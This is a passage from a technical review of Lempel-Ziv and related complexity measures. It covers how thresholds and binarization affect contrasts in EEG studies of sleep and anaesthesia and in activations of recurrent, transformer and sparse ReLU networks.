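Permutation entropy also distinguished waking from sleep well in all three groups of children. At each delay from 8 to 64 milliseconds, it had at least a 90 per cent chance of correctly ranking a random waking recording against a random sleeping one. LZ fell short of 90 per cent in at least one group.

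The comparison is less favorable to ordinal patterns than it looks, for two reasons. The common scale includes differences between the three groups of children, so a measure that varies greatly between groups gets a smaller coefficient even if it changes reliably in sleep. LZ after a median cut may be such a measure, because it responds strongly to large slow waves. The researchers also tried five delays for permutation entropy but only one version of LZ, and the best of five attempts tends to look better than a single one.

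Multiscale LZ could have shown whether a moving threshold helps. Frohlich and colleagues had used its generalized version in their earlier study of Angelman syndrome, where the time scales corresponding to slow delta waves best separated waking from sleep. They concluded that the median cut's bias toward slow activity might improve its accuracy, and used only the median cut in 2022. This reasoning is plausible for Angelman syndrome, but they did not test it by running both versions. The large contrast for permutation entropy at a delay of 8 milliseconds (16 to 40 Hz) suggests that faster activity also carries useful information.

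#### Subtler contrasts

Waking and deep sleep differ so much that many schemes can tell them apart. Dreaming is a harder test because the sleeper may be in the same stage of sleep with or without a dream. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* binarized the Hilbert amplitude at its median and found that LZ complexity differed between stages but did not seem to vary with dream experience. This negative result applies only to the scheme used, since a scheme based on voltage or rank order might still detect a difference.

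### Why cut-offs do not transfer

In the study by Schartner and colleagues, one LZ cut-off separated rest from loss of consciousness in all seven volunteers. That cut-off may not work in another laboratory, because conscious and unconscious values from different procedures can be in the wrong order. Aamodt and colleagues obtained an average LZ of 0.947 in the deepest stage of sleep, while the healthy, awake controls of Liu and colleagues averaged 0.395. Aamodt and colleagues binarized the Hilbert amplitude, combined 12 channels and divided the LZ by that of a shuffled copy, whereas Liu and colleagues binarized the voltage of each channel at its median.

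Complexity values may not be comparable even between studies with apparently similar methods. *Connectome harmonic decomposition tracks the presence of disconnected consciousness during ketamine-induced unresponsiveness* cites Schartner and colleagues for its method and also binarizes the Hilbert amplitude. But it uses the median instead of the mean as the threshold, parses each channel separately and divides by n/log₂(n). Any of these differences can change the values, so a cut-off from one study can't be applied to the other.

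Even the scale of a single measure can be uncertain. In the study by Liu and colleagues, permutation LZ exceeds 0.8 in all three groups, while the long-run limit for patterns of three samples is about 0.61. Strings of about 5,000 symbols, the length used in the study, are unlikely to exceed the limit by so much. The program probably used a logarithm to base 2 instead of the base 6 in the printed formula, which would make every value about 2.6 times as large. This would not affect the comparison between the groups, but a cut-off based on these values would be useless to anyone who followed the printed formula.

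### Contrasts without symbols

If the choice of symbols distorts the contrast between states, a measure that uses the continuous signal directly, such as sample entropy, might give a different result. Sample entropy is calculated from pairs of short stretches of signal that match within a set tolerance, and depends on the share of those pairs that still match when each stretch is one sample longer. If half still match, sample entropy is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. In a more predictable signal, a larger share still match and the entropy is lower.

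Varley, Luppi and colleagues (2020), in *Consciousness & Brain Functional Complexity in Propofol Anaesthesia*, computed LZ and sample entropy on functional MRI recordings from two groups of volunteers. They divided the brain into 234 regions, parsed all regions together for LZ, and averaged sample entropy over the regions. The first group was recorded awake, mildly sedated and moderately sedated, and the second awake and deeply sedated.

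| | LZ | Sample entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First group, awake | 0.967 | 0.662 |
| First group, mild sedation | 0.962 | 0.654 |
| First group, moderate sedation | 0.939 | 0.626 |
| Second group, awake | 0.967 | 0.659 |
| Second group, deep sedation | 0.938 | 0.636 |

From waking to the deepest level of sedation, LZ fell by 0.029 in both groups. This does not show that functional MRI is less sensitive than EEG, where LZ fell by 0.258 under isoflurane, because the drugs, signals and reference values differ. A fairer comparison divides each drop by its standard deviation across people, which gives 1.07 for LZ and 1.03 for sample entropy in the first group, and 0.74 for both in the second. In these recordings, binarizing the signal apparently reduced sensitivity very little.

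The correlations with the concentration of propofol in the blood were also close, at −0.55 for LZ and −0.53 for sample entropy. The two measures disagreed only on the smallest contrast, between waking and mild sedation, which was just significant for LZ (p = 0.05) and not significant for sample entropy. This disagreement is too slight to show that LZ is more sensitive.

The study of children also suggests that permutation entropy showed larger contrasts because it focuses on particular frequencies, not because it avoids binarizing the signal. Modified multiscale entropy, a version of sample entropy, keeps the voltages, but its change in sleep was almost the same as that of LZ (−0.43 compared with −0.42).

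*Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain* concludes that its classification of brain regions is robust to the choice of threshold, but its comparison is between regions during tasks, not between states of consciousness. A different threshold could preserve such a classification and still alter the measured difference between waking and sedation.

### Entropy rate from prediction errors

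Sample entropy doesn't use symbols but still needs a tolerance. In *Spectrally and temporally resolved estimation of neural signal diversity* (2023), Mediano and colleagues propose complexity via state-space entropy rate (CSER), which needs neither and estimates the same quantity as LZ, the entropy rate. CSER is based on the idea that a signal has a high entropy rate if its next value is hard to predict from its past.

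For a single channel, the calculation has four steps:

1. Scale the signal to a variance of one, so that its overall strength has no effect.
2. Fit a state-space model. The model assumes that a hidden state z produces the signal x. At each step, the next state is a linear function of the current one plus Gaussian noise, and x is a linear function of z plus more Gaussian noise.
3. Use the fitted model to predict each sample from all earlier ones, and find the variance σ² of the prediction errors.
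4. Insert this variance into the formula for the entropy of a Gaussian distribution, CSER = ½ log₂(2πe σ²).

The hidden state summarizes everything in the past that helps predict the next sample. Given this state, only the prediction error is new, so the entropy of the error is the entropy rate of the signal.

The simplest example is a Gaussian signal in which each sample is r times the previous one plus fresh noise. The best prediction is r times the last sample, and the error variance is 1 − r². The table compares CSER with the upper limit on the same signal's entropy rate after a median cut.

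| Correlation r between neighbours | Error variance | CSER (bits) | Limit after a median cut (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | −0.28 | 0.34 |

CSER can be negative because the entropy of a continuous value depends on the unit of measurement. Only differences between CSER values have a clear meaning. Both columns fall as r rises, so for signals of this kind the two measures should rank two states in the same order of complexity. The size of the difference can vary between measures. Between r = 0.95 and r = 0.98, CSER falls by 0.65 bits and the limit for the binary string by only 0.13.

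#### LSD, sleep and anaesthesia

Mediano and colleagues compared CSER with LZ on three sets of recordings:

- MEG from 15 people who received LSD or a placebo
- EEG from 9 people during wakeful rest and dreamless non-REM sleep
- recordings from electrodes on the brain surface of 4 macaques, awake and under ketamine with the sedative medetomidine

They resampled all signals to 200 samples a second, removed linear trends and binarized each channel at its mean to compute LZ. Both measures rose under LSD and fell during sleep and anaesthesia. The differences were significant at p < 0.001 for LSD and sleep and at p < 0.05 for the anaesthetised macaques. Maps of where in the brain the measures changed also looked similar.

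The macaque result provides little evidence about ketamine alone, because the animals also received a sedative. Studies of people under ketamine anaesthesia have reported both reduced and preserved complexity.

In simulations, CSER came close to the true entropy rate after about 1,000 samples, while LZ needed far more when the signal had a long memory. The comparison is somewhat indirect because the researchers tested CSER on continuous signals from linear models and LZ on binary strings from a different process.

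#### Which frequencies matter?

CSER can also be written as a sum of contributions from frequency bands. The error variance depends on the average logarithm of the power spectrum, so each band contributes in proportion to its width and to the logarithm of its power. In all three sets of recordings, most of the difference between states came from the gamma band, which the researchers defined as everything above 25 Hz. With LSD, the contributions of all other bands fell slightly.

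The journal eLife published two reviewers' comments with the preprint. One reviewer asked whether this result merely reflects the width of the gamma band. At 200 samples a second, the gamma band covers 75 Hz and the delta band only 3 Hz, so the same proportional change in power would count 25 times as much in gamma. The other reviewer found the result puzzling because power usually changes most at low frequencies between such states.

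The first step of the calculation, which scales the signal's total variance to one, may help explain both points. Suppose that 95 per cent of the variance lies below 25 Hz, and that a drug halves this slow activity without affecting gamma. The total variance falls to 52.5 per cent of its original value. Scaling it back to one makes gamma power appear to rise by a factor of 1.9. Gamma's contribution then rises by 0.35 bits, while that of all lower frequencies falls by 0.01 bits, which matches the pattern found with LSD. The decomposition therefore shows that gamma became stronger relative to the whole signal, but not that gamma activity itself increased.

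#### How much does the agreement prove?

The first reviewer also objected that the study gives an effect size for CSER and for LZ but does not correlate their values across people. The reviewer expected this correlation to be extremely high. If so, CSER adds little to the comparison of states, whereas a lower correlation would mean that the agreement between the averages hides differences between individuals. The preprint that accompanies the reviews is the original, unrevised version.

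Agreement on the sign of the difference in three sets of recordings is an easy test to pass. Earlier studies had found that LZ rises with psychedelics and falls in sleep and anaesthesia, so the researchers chose contrasts that LZ was known to detect. These contrasts can show that CSER works, but they are unlikely to reveal what binarization loses. The loss would be easier to see in contrasts near the limit of detection, where one measure might succeed and the other fail. With 9 sleepers and 4 macaques, even a considerable loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed.

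For a single channel, CSER depends only on the shape of the power spectrum, or equivalently on the autocorrelation. Since CSER moves in the same direction as LZ, the spectrum is enough to account for the sign of these contrasts. This supports the argument of Montoya and colleagues that researchers should check LZ against autocorrelation before interpreting it as something more. The agreement between the two measures does not show whether LZ also reflects nonlinear structure, which CSER cannot detect.

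The first reviewer also doubted that LZ is special, since it discards the size of the signal and, as far as the reviewer knew, no study had shown it to be more sensitive than sample entropy. Varley and colleagues and Frohlich and colleagues both found nearly equal contrasts with LZ and versions of sample entropy, which is consistent with this doubt. The reviewer's claim that LZ and permutation entropy are "nearly guaranteed" to be extremely highly correlated is less convincing, because in the children with Angelman syndrome, permutation entropy changed much more than LZ at some delays and not at all at another.

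#### A reversal without any symbols

Some choices that can affect a contrast remain even when symbols are avoided. *On the Operational Utility of Measures of Multichannel EEGs* (2021) compared recordings from 12 healthy people with their eyes open and closed. To compute LZ, the researchers combined ten channels into their first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance, and binarized it at the median. They did this both with and without first giving all channels the same variance. Both versions of LZ were higher with eyes open, and the two were highly correlated.

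The study also tested integrated synergy, which measures how much better a whole system's past predicts its future than the pasts of its separate parts do. Like CSER, the calculation fits a linear Gaussian model to the voltages and needs no symbols. With a model that used only one past sample, integrated synergy was higher with eyes closed. When the researchers used a statistical criterion to choose the number of past samples, which came to between three and six, integrated synergy was higher with eyes open, in agreement with LZ.

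CSER may be less vulnerable to this problem. Its developers deliberately fitted artificial signals with models that were too simple, and still recovered the entropy rate with high accuracy. But those signals came from linear models of the same type, so the test does not show how CSER behaves when real brain activity departs from the model's assumptions.

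## What happens when continuous activations in artificial networks are binarized?

The activations of an artificial network are the numbers its units output. A researcher can read them without measurement noise and arrange them in a table like a multichannel EEG recording. The rows of an EEG table are electrodes and the columns are time samples, but for an artificial network the researcher has to choose what the rows and columns represent before setting any threshold.

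### Which units, and what counts as time?

A recurrent network processes its input step by step, and its state at each step depends on its previous state. The steps form a natural time axis, so the network's activations are the closest match to a brain recording.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have two possible time axes. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to the vector it received. This running sum is the residual stream. A researcher can follow one coordinate of the residual stream from token to token, or from block to block for a single token.

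Following a coordinate from block to block gives very short strings. GPT-2-medium, a language model from 2019, has 24 blocks, so each coordinate yields 24 symbols. A constant string of that length scores 0.38 when normalized by n/log₂(n), compared with 0.06 for a constant string over 256 tokens. Values can also persist from block to block, because each block adds its output to the existing values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once an extremely large activation emerges at one layer, it stays stable across the middle layers that follow. With a threshold well below that activation, the coordinate's string would be a run of ones across those layers. The hidden neurons inside the blocks form no series across blocks, because the seventh neuron of one block has no special relation to the seventh neuron of the next.

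Tokens give longer strings, but the order of the symbols depends on the text. If a model writes the same word 256 times, its activations will probably repeat too, and a low LZ may only reflect the repetitive text. Computing LZ on the tokens themselves would be a simple way to check for this.

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) treats each generated token as a time step. Ugail and Howard recorded 32 randomly chosen activation coordinates from each of four blocks of GPT-2-medium while it generated 256 tokens per trial. Their index combines the strength of long-range correlations with the variability of synchronization between coordinates. It averaged 0.41 for prompts that asked for explanations or plans, −0.19 when highly random sampling disrupted the text, and −0.58 when the prompt asked for a repeated word or phrase.

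In two further conditions, they damaged blocks 20 to 23 but recorded only blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Information moves upward through the blocks, so the damage cannot change the recorded activations for the same text. The lower averages of the damaged models (0.17 and 0.19, neither significantly different from 0.41) must come from chance or from the different text those models wrote. The statistical tests are also hard to reconcile with the averages. The gap between explanation and repetition is almost eight times its standard error, yet the reported t-value is 2.48.

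Some networks have no time axis. An image classifier, for example, processes each picture independently, so their order is arbitrary, and reordering them would change LZ without changing the network.

### Where researchers have used LZ

Ugail and Howard cite LZ but do not compute it on the language model. For their earlier EEG index, described in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (2025), they binarized the Hilbert amplitude at its median and combined the resulting LZ with a measure of how strongly slow rhythms modulate fast ones. They left this whole component out of the language-model index because the modulation estimates varied too much with only 256 tokens.

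Most other work on artificial networks applies LZ to outputs that are already binary. *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) and *Impact of Neuron Models on Spiking Neural Networks performance* (2025) study networks whose units communicate through all-or-nothing spikes. The researchers fed in 1,024-bit strings, converted the spikes back into zeros and ones, and used LZ to classify the results. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) uses LZ76 to test whether models favor simple outputs. It suggests the mean as a threshold but restricts this part of the analysis to models with a single binary output, which need no threshold.

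None of these studies had to decide what counts as high or low for a continuous hidden unit. One experiment from December 2025 did.

### A noise pulse in small agents

The experiment adapted the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to small agents in a simulated grid world. In episodes of at most 32 steps, the agents had to remember a color and an object type and report them later. They learned by imitating a hand-written program that solved the task.

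One design had a recurrent core and a workspace, a shared memory of four slots with 16 numbers each. The design follows global workspace theory, which links conscious access to a limited store that makes information available to many processes at once. The agent reported both cues correctly in 99.5 per cent of episodes with all four slots, 28.1 per cent with two, and 0 per cent with none.

To measure complexity, the researcher injected a pulse of noise into the workspace, recorded the states that followed, binarized them and compressed the result with a gzip-style algorithm. A larger compressed file counted as higher complexity. The workspace agent scored lowest. It should have scored highest if workspace agents are more integrated and integration raises complexity, which is the assumption behind using PCI on the brain. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 20 random seeds,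 each a separately trained agent.

| Agent | Raw complexity |
|---|---|
| Feedforward, no memory | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent, no workspace | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Recurrent with workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

The gap between the two recurrent agents is more than 20 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. The researcher offers three explanations, which could all be true:

- The workspace drives many units at once, so their activity is redundant and compresses well.
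- The bottleneck and normalization pull the network back toward a few stable patterns, so the effects of the pulse die away.
- The pulse pushes the simpler agents into disorganized behavior, which is hard to compress but doesn't reflect useful processing.

The researcher concludes that the complexity of an internal trajectory cannot serve as a measure of integration across different architectures, but regards the result as specific to these agents, not a refutation of PCI in the brain. The researcher also tried to separate organized activity from disorder with a second score, the complexity on correct trials minus the complexity on incorrect trials. Together with a measure of how widely the workspace shares information, this score explained about 17 per cent of the variation in how poorly agents generalized, compared with about 15 per cent for that measure alone.

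#### Could binarization have contributed?

The methods section does not state the threshold or whether each unit had its own. It also mentions no normalization, but 0.84 cannot be a compressed file's size in bytes, so it must have been scaled. If the researcher divided by the original file size, the result depends on how the file stored the bits. Random bits packed eight to a byte barely compress, while the same bits stored as one character each shrink to about an eighth of their original size.

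A common threshold could lower the score of a memory that holds steady values. Suppose two units fluctuate around different levels for four steps:

| Unit | Activations | Cut at the overall mean, 0.5 | Cut at the unit's own median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 1111 | 1010 |
| B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0000 | 0110 |

Reading the binarized values column by column gives 10101010 with the common threshold, which has three LZ76 words, and 10011100 with the separate medians, which has five. Researchers normally remove such offsets from EEG before binarizing it, but a workspace slot is supposed to hold its value. If the plain recurrent units fluctuated around the threshold and the workspace units stayed on one side of it, binarization alone would create part of the gap in complexity between them.

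Workspace contents that change slowly could lower the score at any threshold. The agents rarely wrote to the workspace or filled it. If three slots kept their contents and the bits of the fourth were random, the entropy rate would be 0.25 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit if all four varied at random. The researcher makes a similar point about stable patterns, but this effect concerns how long a memory lasts and need not involve integration.

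The comparison is also flawed because neither baseline has a workspace, and the methods do not specify where the pulse was applied in the baselines or which of their states went into the file. The feedforward agent has no memory, so a brief pulse can affect its later states only by changing an action and thus its next observations. Its score of 0.84 probably reflects changing observations more than any response to the pulse. The description also does not mention subtracting an undisturbed run, so ordinary task activity may have counted as part of the response in all three agents.

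The researcher could test how much of the gap depends on binarization by repeating the analysis with a common threshold, with separate medians, and with a measure that uses the continuous states. If the gap appeared in all three analyses, it would strengthen their explanation.

### Applying the EEG schemes to activations

#### Median and mean

A median cut works on any continuous unit that varies, but it gives every unit the same influence on LZ. A unit that fluctuates by 0.001 produces as many symbols as one that fluctuates by 10, although the first may have almost no effect on the rest of the network. Electrodes on the same scalp seldom differ that much. (In units that output exactly zero much of the time, a median cut may no longer give half ones.)

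Extreme values can distort a threshold set at the mean, and transformers produce them regularly. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a few coordinates in every transformer examined so far reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These values usually occur at a single token position and vary little between inputs. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) measures them by the ratio of a layer's largest absolute value to its median absolute value.

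Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 256 tokens and lies between −1 and 1 at all the others. Its mean is about 3.9, which is above every ordinary value, so binarizing at the mean gives a one followed by 255 zeros. This string has three words, and its normalized LZ is 0.09 however irregular the other 255 values are. Binarizing at the median avoids the problem because the outlier hardly changes the median. Leaving out the token with the massive activation would also work, but the study should report the omission.

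#### Hilbert amplitude

The Hilbert amplitude, which Schartner and colleagues used for EEG, describes the strength of a rhythm. It can be calculated at every step of an artificial unit's activation, but there is no general reason to expect rhythms there.

Filtering first does not solve this, because a narrow filter makes almost any irregular series look like an oscillation. Ugail and Howard filtered their activations to between 0.05 and 0.15 cycles per token, which keeps waves lasting about 7 to 20 tokens, before computing phases with the Hilbert transform. They acknowledge that tokens have no physiological sampling rate and recommend repeating the analysis with other bands. Gaussian noise in that band would also have an amplitude that rises and falls, and binarizing that amplitude at its mean would give about 21 switches between 0 and 1 in 256 tokens. Before binarizing the amplitude, a researcher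 should check that the spectrum of the unfiltered activations has a peak.

#### Ordinal patterns

Ordinal patterns record whether activations rise or fall, so the steps must have a meaningful order. Tokens, recurrent steps and blocks do, although 24 blocks give only 22 patterns of three values. The units within a layer do not, because their numbering is arbitrary. Shuffling them together with their connections would change the patterns but leave the network the same.

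Massive activations have little effect on rank-order patterns. In the 256-token example, the value of 1,000 is part of only one pattern of three successive samples, so the other 253 patterns don't change. But rank order has the same problem as the median with units that hardly vary.

### A network without a noisy baseline

In brain recordings, PCI sets its threshold from random fluctuations before the pulse. Most trained networks have no such fluctuations when they run. Given the same input and starting state, they compute the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. A language model chooses its next token at random, but its activations repeat if the text is fixed.

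A researcher can run the network twice, once with a pulse and once without, and subtract one run from the other. The difference is exactly the effect of the pulse, so the researcher doesn't need to average over 200 trials.

However, the difference before the pulse is exactly zero, so the threshold is also zero and any effect, even one of 0.000001, counts as significant. If the pulse reaches every unit at every step, the table contains only ones, so its source entropy is zero and the PCI formula divides by zero. If the pulse reaches only some units, the table mainly shows which units are connected to the pulse site.

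In a transformer, such a map is predictable from the architecture. Suppose a researcher disturbs the output of block 5 at the tenth token and holds the text fixed. The pulse can affect later blocks at the tenth token and all later tokens, but it cannot affect block 5 or any earlier block at the eleventh token. If the model instead generates its own text, the pulse may change one word and, through that word, every block at later tokens.

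A useful threshold must be based on some source of variation, such as differences between inputs. The researcher runs the network on many texts or episodes, measures how much each unit normally differs between them, and writes a one where the pulse changes the unit by more than that. The score therefore depends on which inputs the researcher selects.

The other way to set the threshold is to inject noise. The researcher adds small random numbers to the activations at every step and derives the threshold from their effect. This is closer to the procedure used for brain recordings, but the researcher chooses the noise level, whereas in an EEG it depends on the brain and the equipment. Suppose the effect of a pulse starts at 1 and halves at each step. With a threshold of 0.1, a unit gets four ones. Noise a tenth as strong would lower the threshold to about 0.01 and give the unit seven ones.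 It would therefore be best to report results for several noise levels.

### Rotating the coordinates

A coordinate of a residual stream may have no identity comparable to an electrode's position on the head, because rotating all the coordinates and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the simplest form of the argument. Let h be a row of activations and W the weights that read it. A rotation matrix Q satisfies QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix that changes nothing, so

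(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW.

Changing the activations from h to hQ and the weights from W to QᵀW leaves the result the same. The next example has four steps and two coordinates, x and y, which a unit weights by 1 and 2. Rotating by 45 degrees replaces x and y with (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Median cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1100 |
| y | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1010 |
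| (x − y)/√2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 1100 |
| (x + y)/√2 | 2.1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −2.1 | 1100 |

The original coordinates give the string 11100100, which has four Lempel-Ziv words, while the rotated coordinates give 11110000, which has three. If the reading unit's weights are adjusted for the rotation, to −1/√2 and 3/√2, it outputs 4, 0, 0, −4 in both cases, so the rotation changes LZ without changing what the network computes.

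Rotating the coordinates can change LZ systematically. If x is a slow wave of amplitude 1 and y is a fast wave of amplitude 0.2, binarizing y at its median captures every cycle of the fast wave. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates contain the slow wave, which hides the fast one most of the time, as in the EEG example.

#### Which coordinates can rotate?

*SliceGPT* (2024) proves this invariance for the residual stream of transformers that use RMSNorm, which rescales each vector by its size. Rotating a vector doesn't change its size, so the rescaling stays the same. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on the axes. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, SliceGPT deals with this by moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights.

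Rotating the inputs to the hidden neurons inside a block would change the result, because each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) therefore rotates the residual stream but only reorders the hidden neurons. Reordering leaves every single-unit LZ value unchanged, but it can alter multichannel LZ by changing the order of symbols within each column.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged when the architecture singles out its coordinates, and reserves the word "neuron" for those coordinates. By this criterion, hidden neurons are better rows for LZ than the coordinates of the residual stream. But a neuron does not necessarily represent one thing, and the same paper finds that features often do not line up with neurons.

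Rotated models also exist in practice. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models to spread out their extreme values, so that they can run on four-bit numbers. Before the rounding to four bits, the rotated model produces the same text as the original. In a residual stream with 1,024 coordinates, a typical rotation would turn a single activation of 1,000 into values of around 31 in every coordinate. If that activation occurred at one token in 256, thresholding the original coordinate at its mean would give an almost constant string, whereas after rotation it would move each coordinate's mean by only about 0.1.

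#### Do trained networks prefer certain axes?

Training can favor particular axes even when the network is free to rotate them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found similar patterns of response along individual residual coordinates in independently trained models. This preference was close to zero before training, and after training it was still weaker than in the brain's perceptual areas or in image networks. One proposed reason is that a few hidden neurons supply most of the input to some coordinates, which then respond much as those neurons do.

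*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that transformers with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If so, two such models could differ in LZ merely because their axes differ. Partial preferences for particular axes limit this effect but do not rule it out.

A researcher can measure how much LZ depends on the choice of axes by rotating the activations at random many times and computing LZ each time. If the difference between two conditions is much larger than the spread across rotations, the choice of axes is unlikely to explain it. Using principal components as rows would remove most of the dependence, because the components rotate with the data. But a median cut would give the smallest component as much influence as the largest, so the researcher would have to decide how many to keep.

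Measures based on prediction avoid the threshold that makes LZ depend on how the activations are rotated. A joint version of the state-space entropy rate (CSER), which predicts all units together, has the same value after any rotation. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) applies a related idea to transformers and recurrent networks. The researchers insert a layer that compresses the hidden states and predicts the next ones from earlier ones, and use the prediction loss as a measure of complexity. The loss correlated with task complexity in several domains. This method requires training an extra layer for each model, whereas LZ needs only the activations and a threshold.

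## Is zero the right threshold for sparse ReLU activations?

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get its pre-activation. It outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A researcher can therefore binarize the unit by writing 1 when its output is positive and 0 when it is silent. This threshold stays at zero however long the recording is. In EEG, no voltage separates activity from silence, so the threshold has to come from the data, and a median or mean can change as the recording gets longer.

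Zero also has an advantage over other fixed thresholds because rescaling a unit's outputs doesn't change its binary string. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its outputs ten times as large, but the network still computes the same function. A threshold of zero gives the same string after this change, but a threshold of 0.5 can turn some of the string's 0s into 1s.

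Definitions differ on which symbol to write at exactly zero. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser (2024), in *CantorNet*, write 1 only for strictly positive values, whereas *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) writes 1 when the pre-activation is at or above zero. The two rules almost always give the same symbol for pre-activations, because these are rarely exactly zero. Applied to ReLU outputs, however, the second rule makes every symbol a 1, because the outputs are never negative.

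### What the on-off pattern determines

The on-off symbols of all units for one input form an activation pattern. If ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity, this pattern determines which linear function (plus a constant) the network applies to the input. Active units pass on their pre-activations unchanged and silent units output zero, so for a given pattern the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights.

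For example, take a network with one input x and two units, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). The network's output is the first unit's output minus twice the second's.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Pattern | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | x | 0 | 10 | x |
| x > 1 | x | x − 1 | 11 | 2 − x |

Only with a threshold of zero does a switch in the binary string usually mean that the network has started to apply a different function.

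*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) shows that the patterns divide the input space into convex regions with flat sides, and that the network computes a linear function within each region. Different patterns can share the same linear function, although Lewandowski and colleagues describe the match as one-to-one. For example, if two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and the network subtracts the second from the first, the output is x for both positive and negative inputs, but the pattern changes from 10 to 01. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that a network has at least as many pattern regions as linear regions, and that the two numbers are usually very close.

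In a transformer, the result holds only inside a feed-forward layer (the part of each block that contains the hidden neurons), because attention and normalization are also nonlinear. Some models use squared ReLU, which outputs the square of a positive pre-activation. In these models, the pattern determines a quadratic function instead of a linear one.

Many patterns can never occur. In the two-unit example, 01 is impossible because no number is above 1 without also being above 0. A single layer of eight units with one input has at most nine patterns, out of 256 possible combinations. Deeper networks can have more patterns. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a lower bound showing that two layers of four units can divide the same input into at least 20 linear regions.

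Normalizing multichannel LZ by a shuffled reference can lower the score even when the inputs are random. Suppose an eight-unit layer has nine regions and random inputs fall into them equally often. Each column of symbols then carries log₂(9), or 3.2 bits. Shuffling each unit's row separately creates patterns the layer cannot produce and raises this to 6.4 bits, so the normalized score tends to 0.50 although the inputs are completely random.

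### Median and mean cuts on a sparse unit

A ReLU unit that is active on 5 per cent of steps has a median output of zero. Writing 1 for values above the median therefore gives the same string as a threshold of zero, but writing 1 for values at or above the median gives all ones. The rule for ties rarely matters in EEG, but here it determines whether the string contains any information.

A threshold at the mean depends on the size of the active values. Suppose the pre-activation is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If the unit is active on 5 per cent of steps, the pre-activation has a mean of −1.64 and the average output is only 0.02, so few active values fall below the threshold. If the unit is active on half the steps, the average output is 0.40 and many weakly active values fall below it.

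| Share of steps on which the unit is active | Ones, zero cut | Ones, mean cut on ReLU | Ones, mean cut on squared ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 17.0% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 34.5% | 24.0% |

Squaring the outputs does not change which of them are zero, so thresholding at zero gives the same string for both kinds of unit. Thresholding at the mean gives different strings, because squaring makes large values count more toward the mean.

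The other EEG schemes suit sparse units poorly. The Hilbert transform spreads activity into silent steps. If a unit outputs 1 at a single step and zero everywhere else, its Hilbert amplitude is 0.64 one step before and after. Ordinal patterns rank the values in each window, and sparse units produce many ties. If a unit is active on a random 5 per cent of steps, about 86 per cent of its three-step windows contain only zeros, so the rule for ranking ties determines most of the string.

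### How sparse are trained networks?

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) traces the observation that ordinary training makes transformers sparse to 2021 and 2023 studies of ReLU models. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2026) followed a language model with 162 million parameters and squared ReLU through training. Zeros rose from about half of its feed-forward activations at the start to 82 per cent later.

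In Nemotron-H, an Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters, a reported 92.7 per cent of feed-forward activations were exactly zero. The table gives the reported figures for five layers and, for each layer, the source entropy H(p), which is the long-run limit of uncorrected LZ.

| Layer | Zeros | H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 95.9% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 93.4% | 0.35 |
| 32 | 91.6% | 0.42 |
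| 27 | 86.5% | 0.57 |

The limit for layer 27 is three times that for layer 1. Ranking these layers by uncorrected LZ would mostly rank them by sparsity, unless the order of the symbols were far more predictable in some layers than in others. Comparisons across training have the same problem. In the smaller model, the limit falls from 1 to 0.68, so uncorrected LZ could drop by about a third even if the ones stayed in random order.

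Sparsity also varies within a text. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 hidden units per feed-forward layer. Without a sparsity penalty, an average of 911 units (16 per cent) were active for each token. With a mild one, the average fell below 30 with almost no loss of performance. Many more units were active on the first few tokens than on later ones. Fragments of web addresses activated few units, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. The share of ones therefore changes with position and content, which violates the stationarity assumption. Starting the window after the first tokens would partly fix this.

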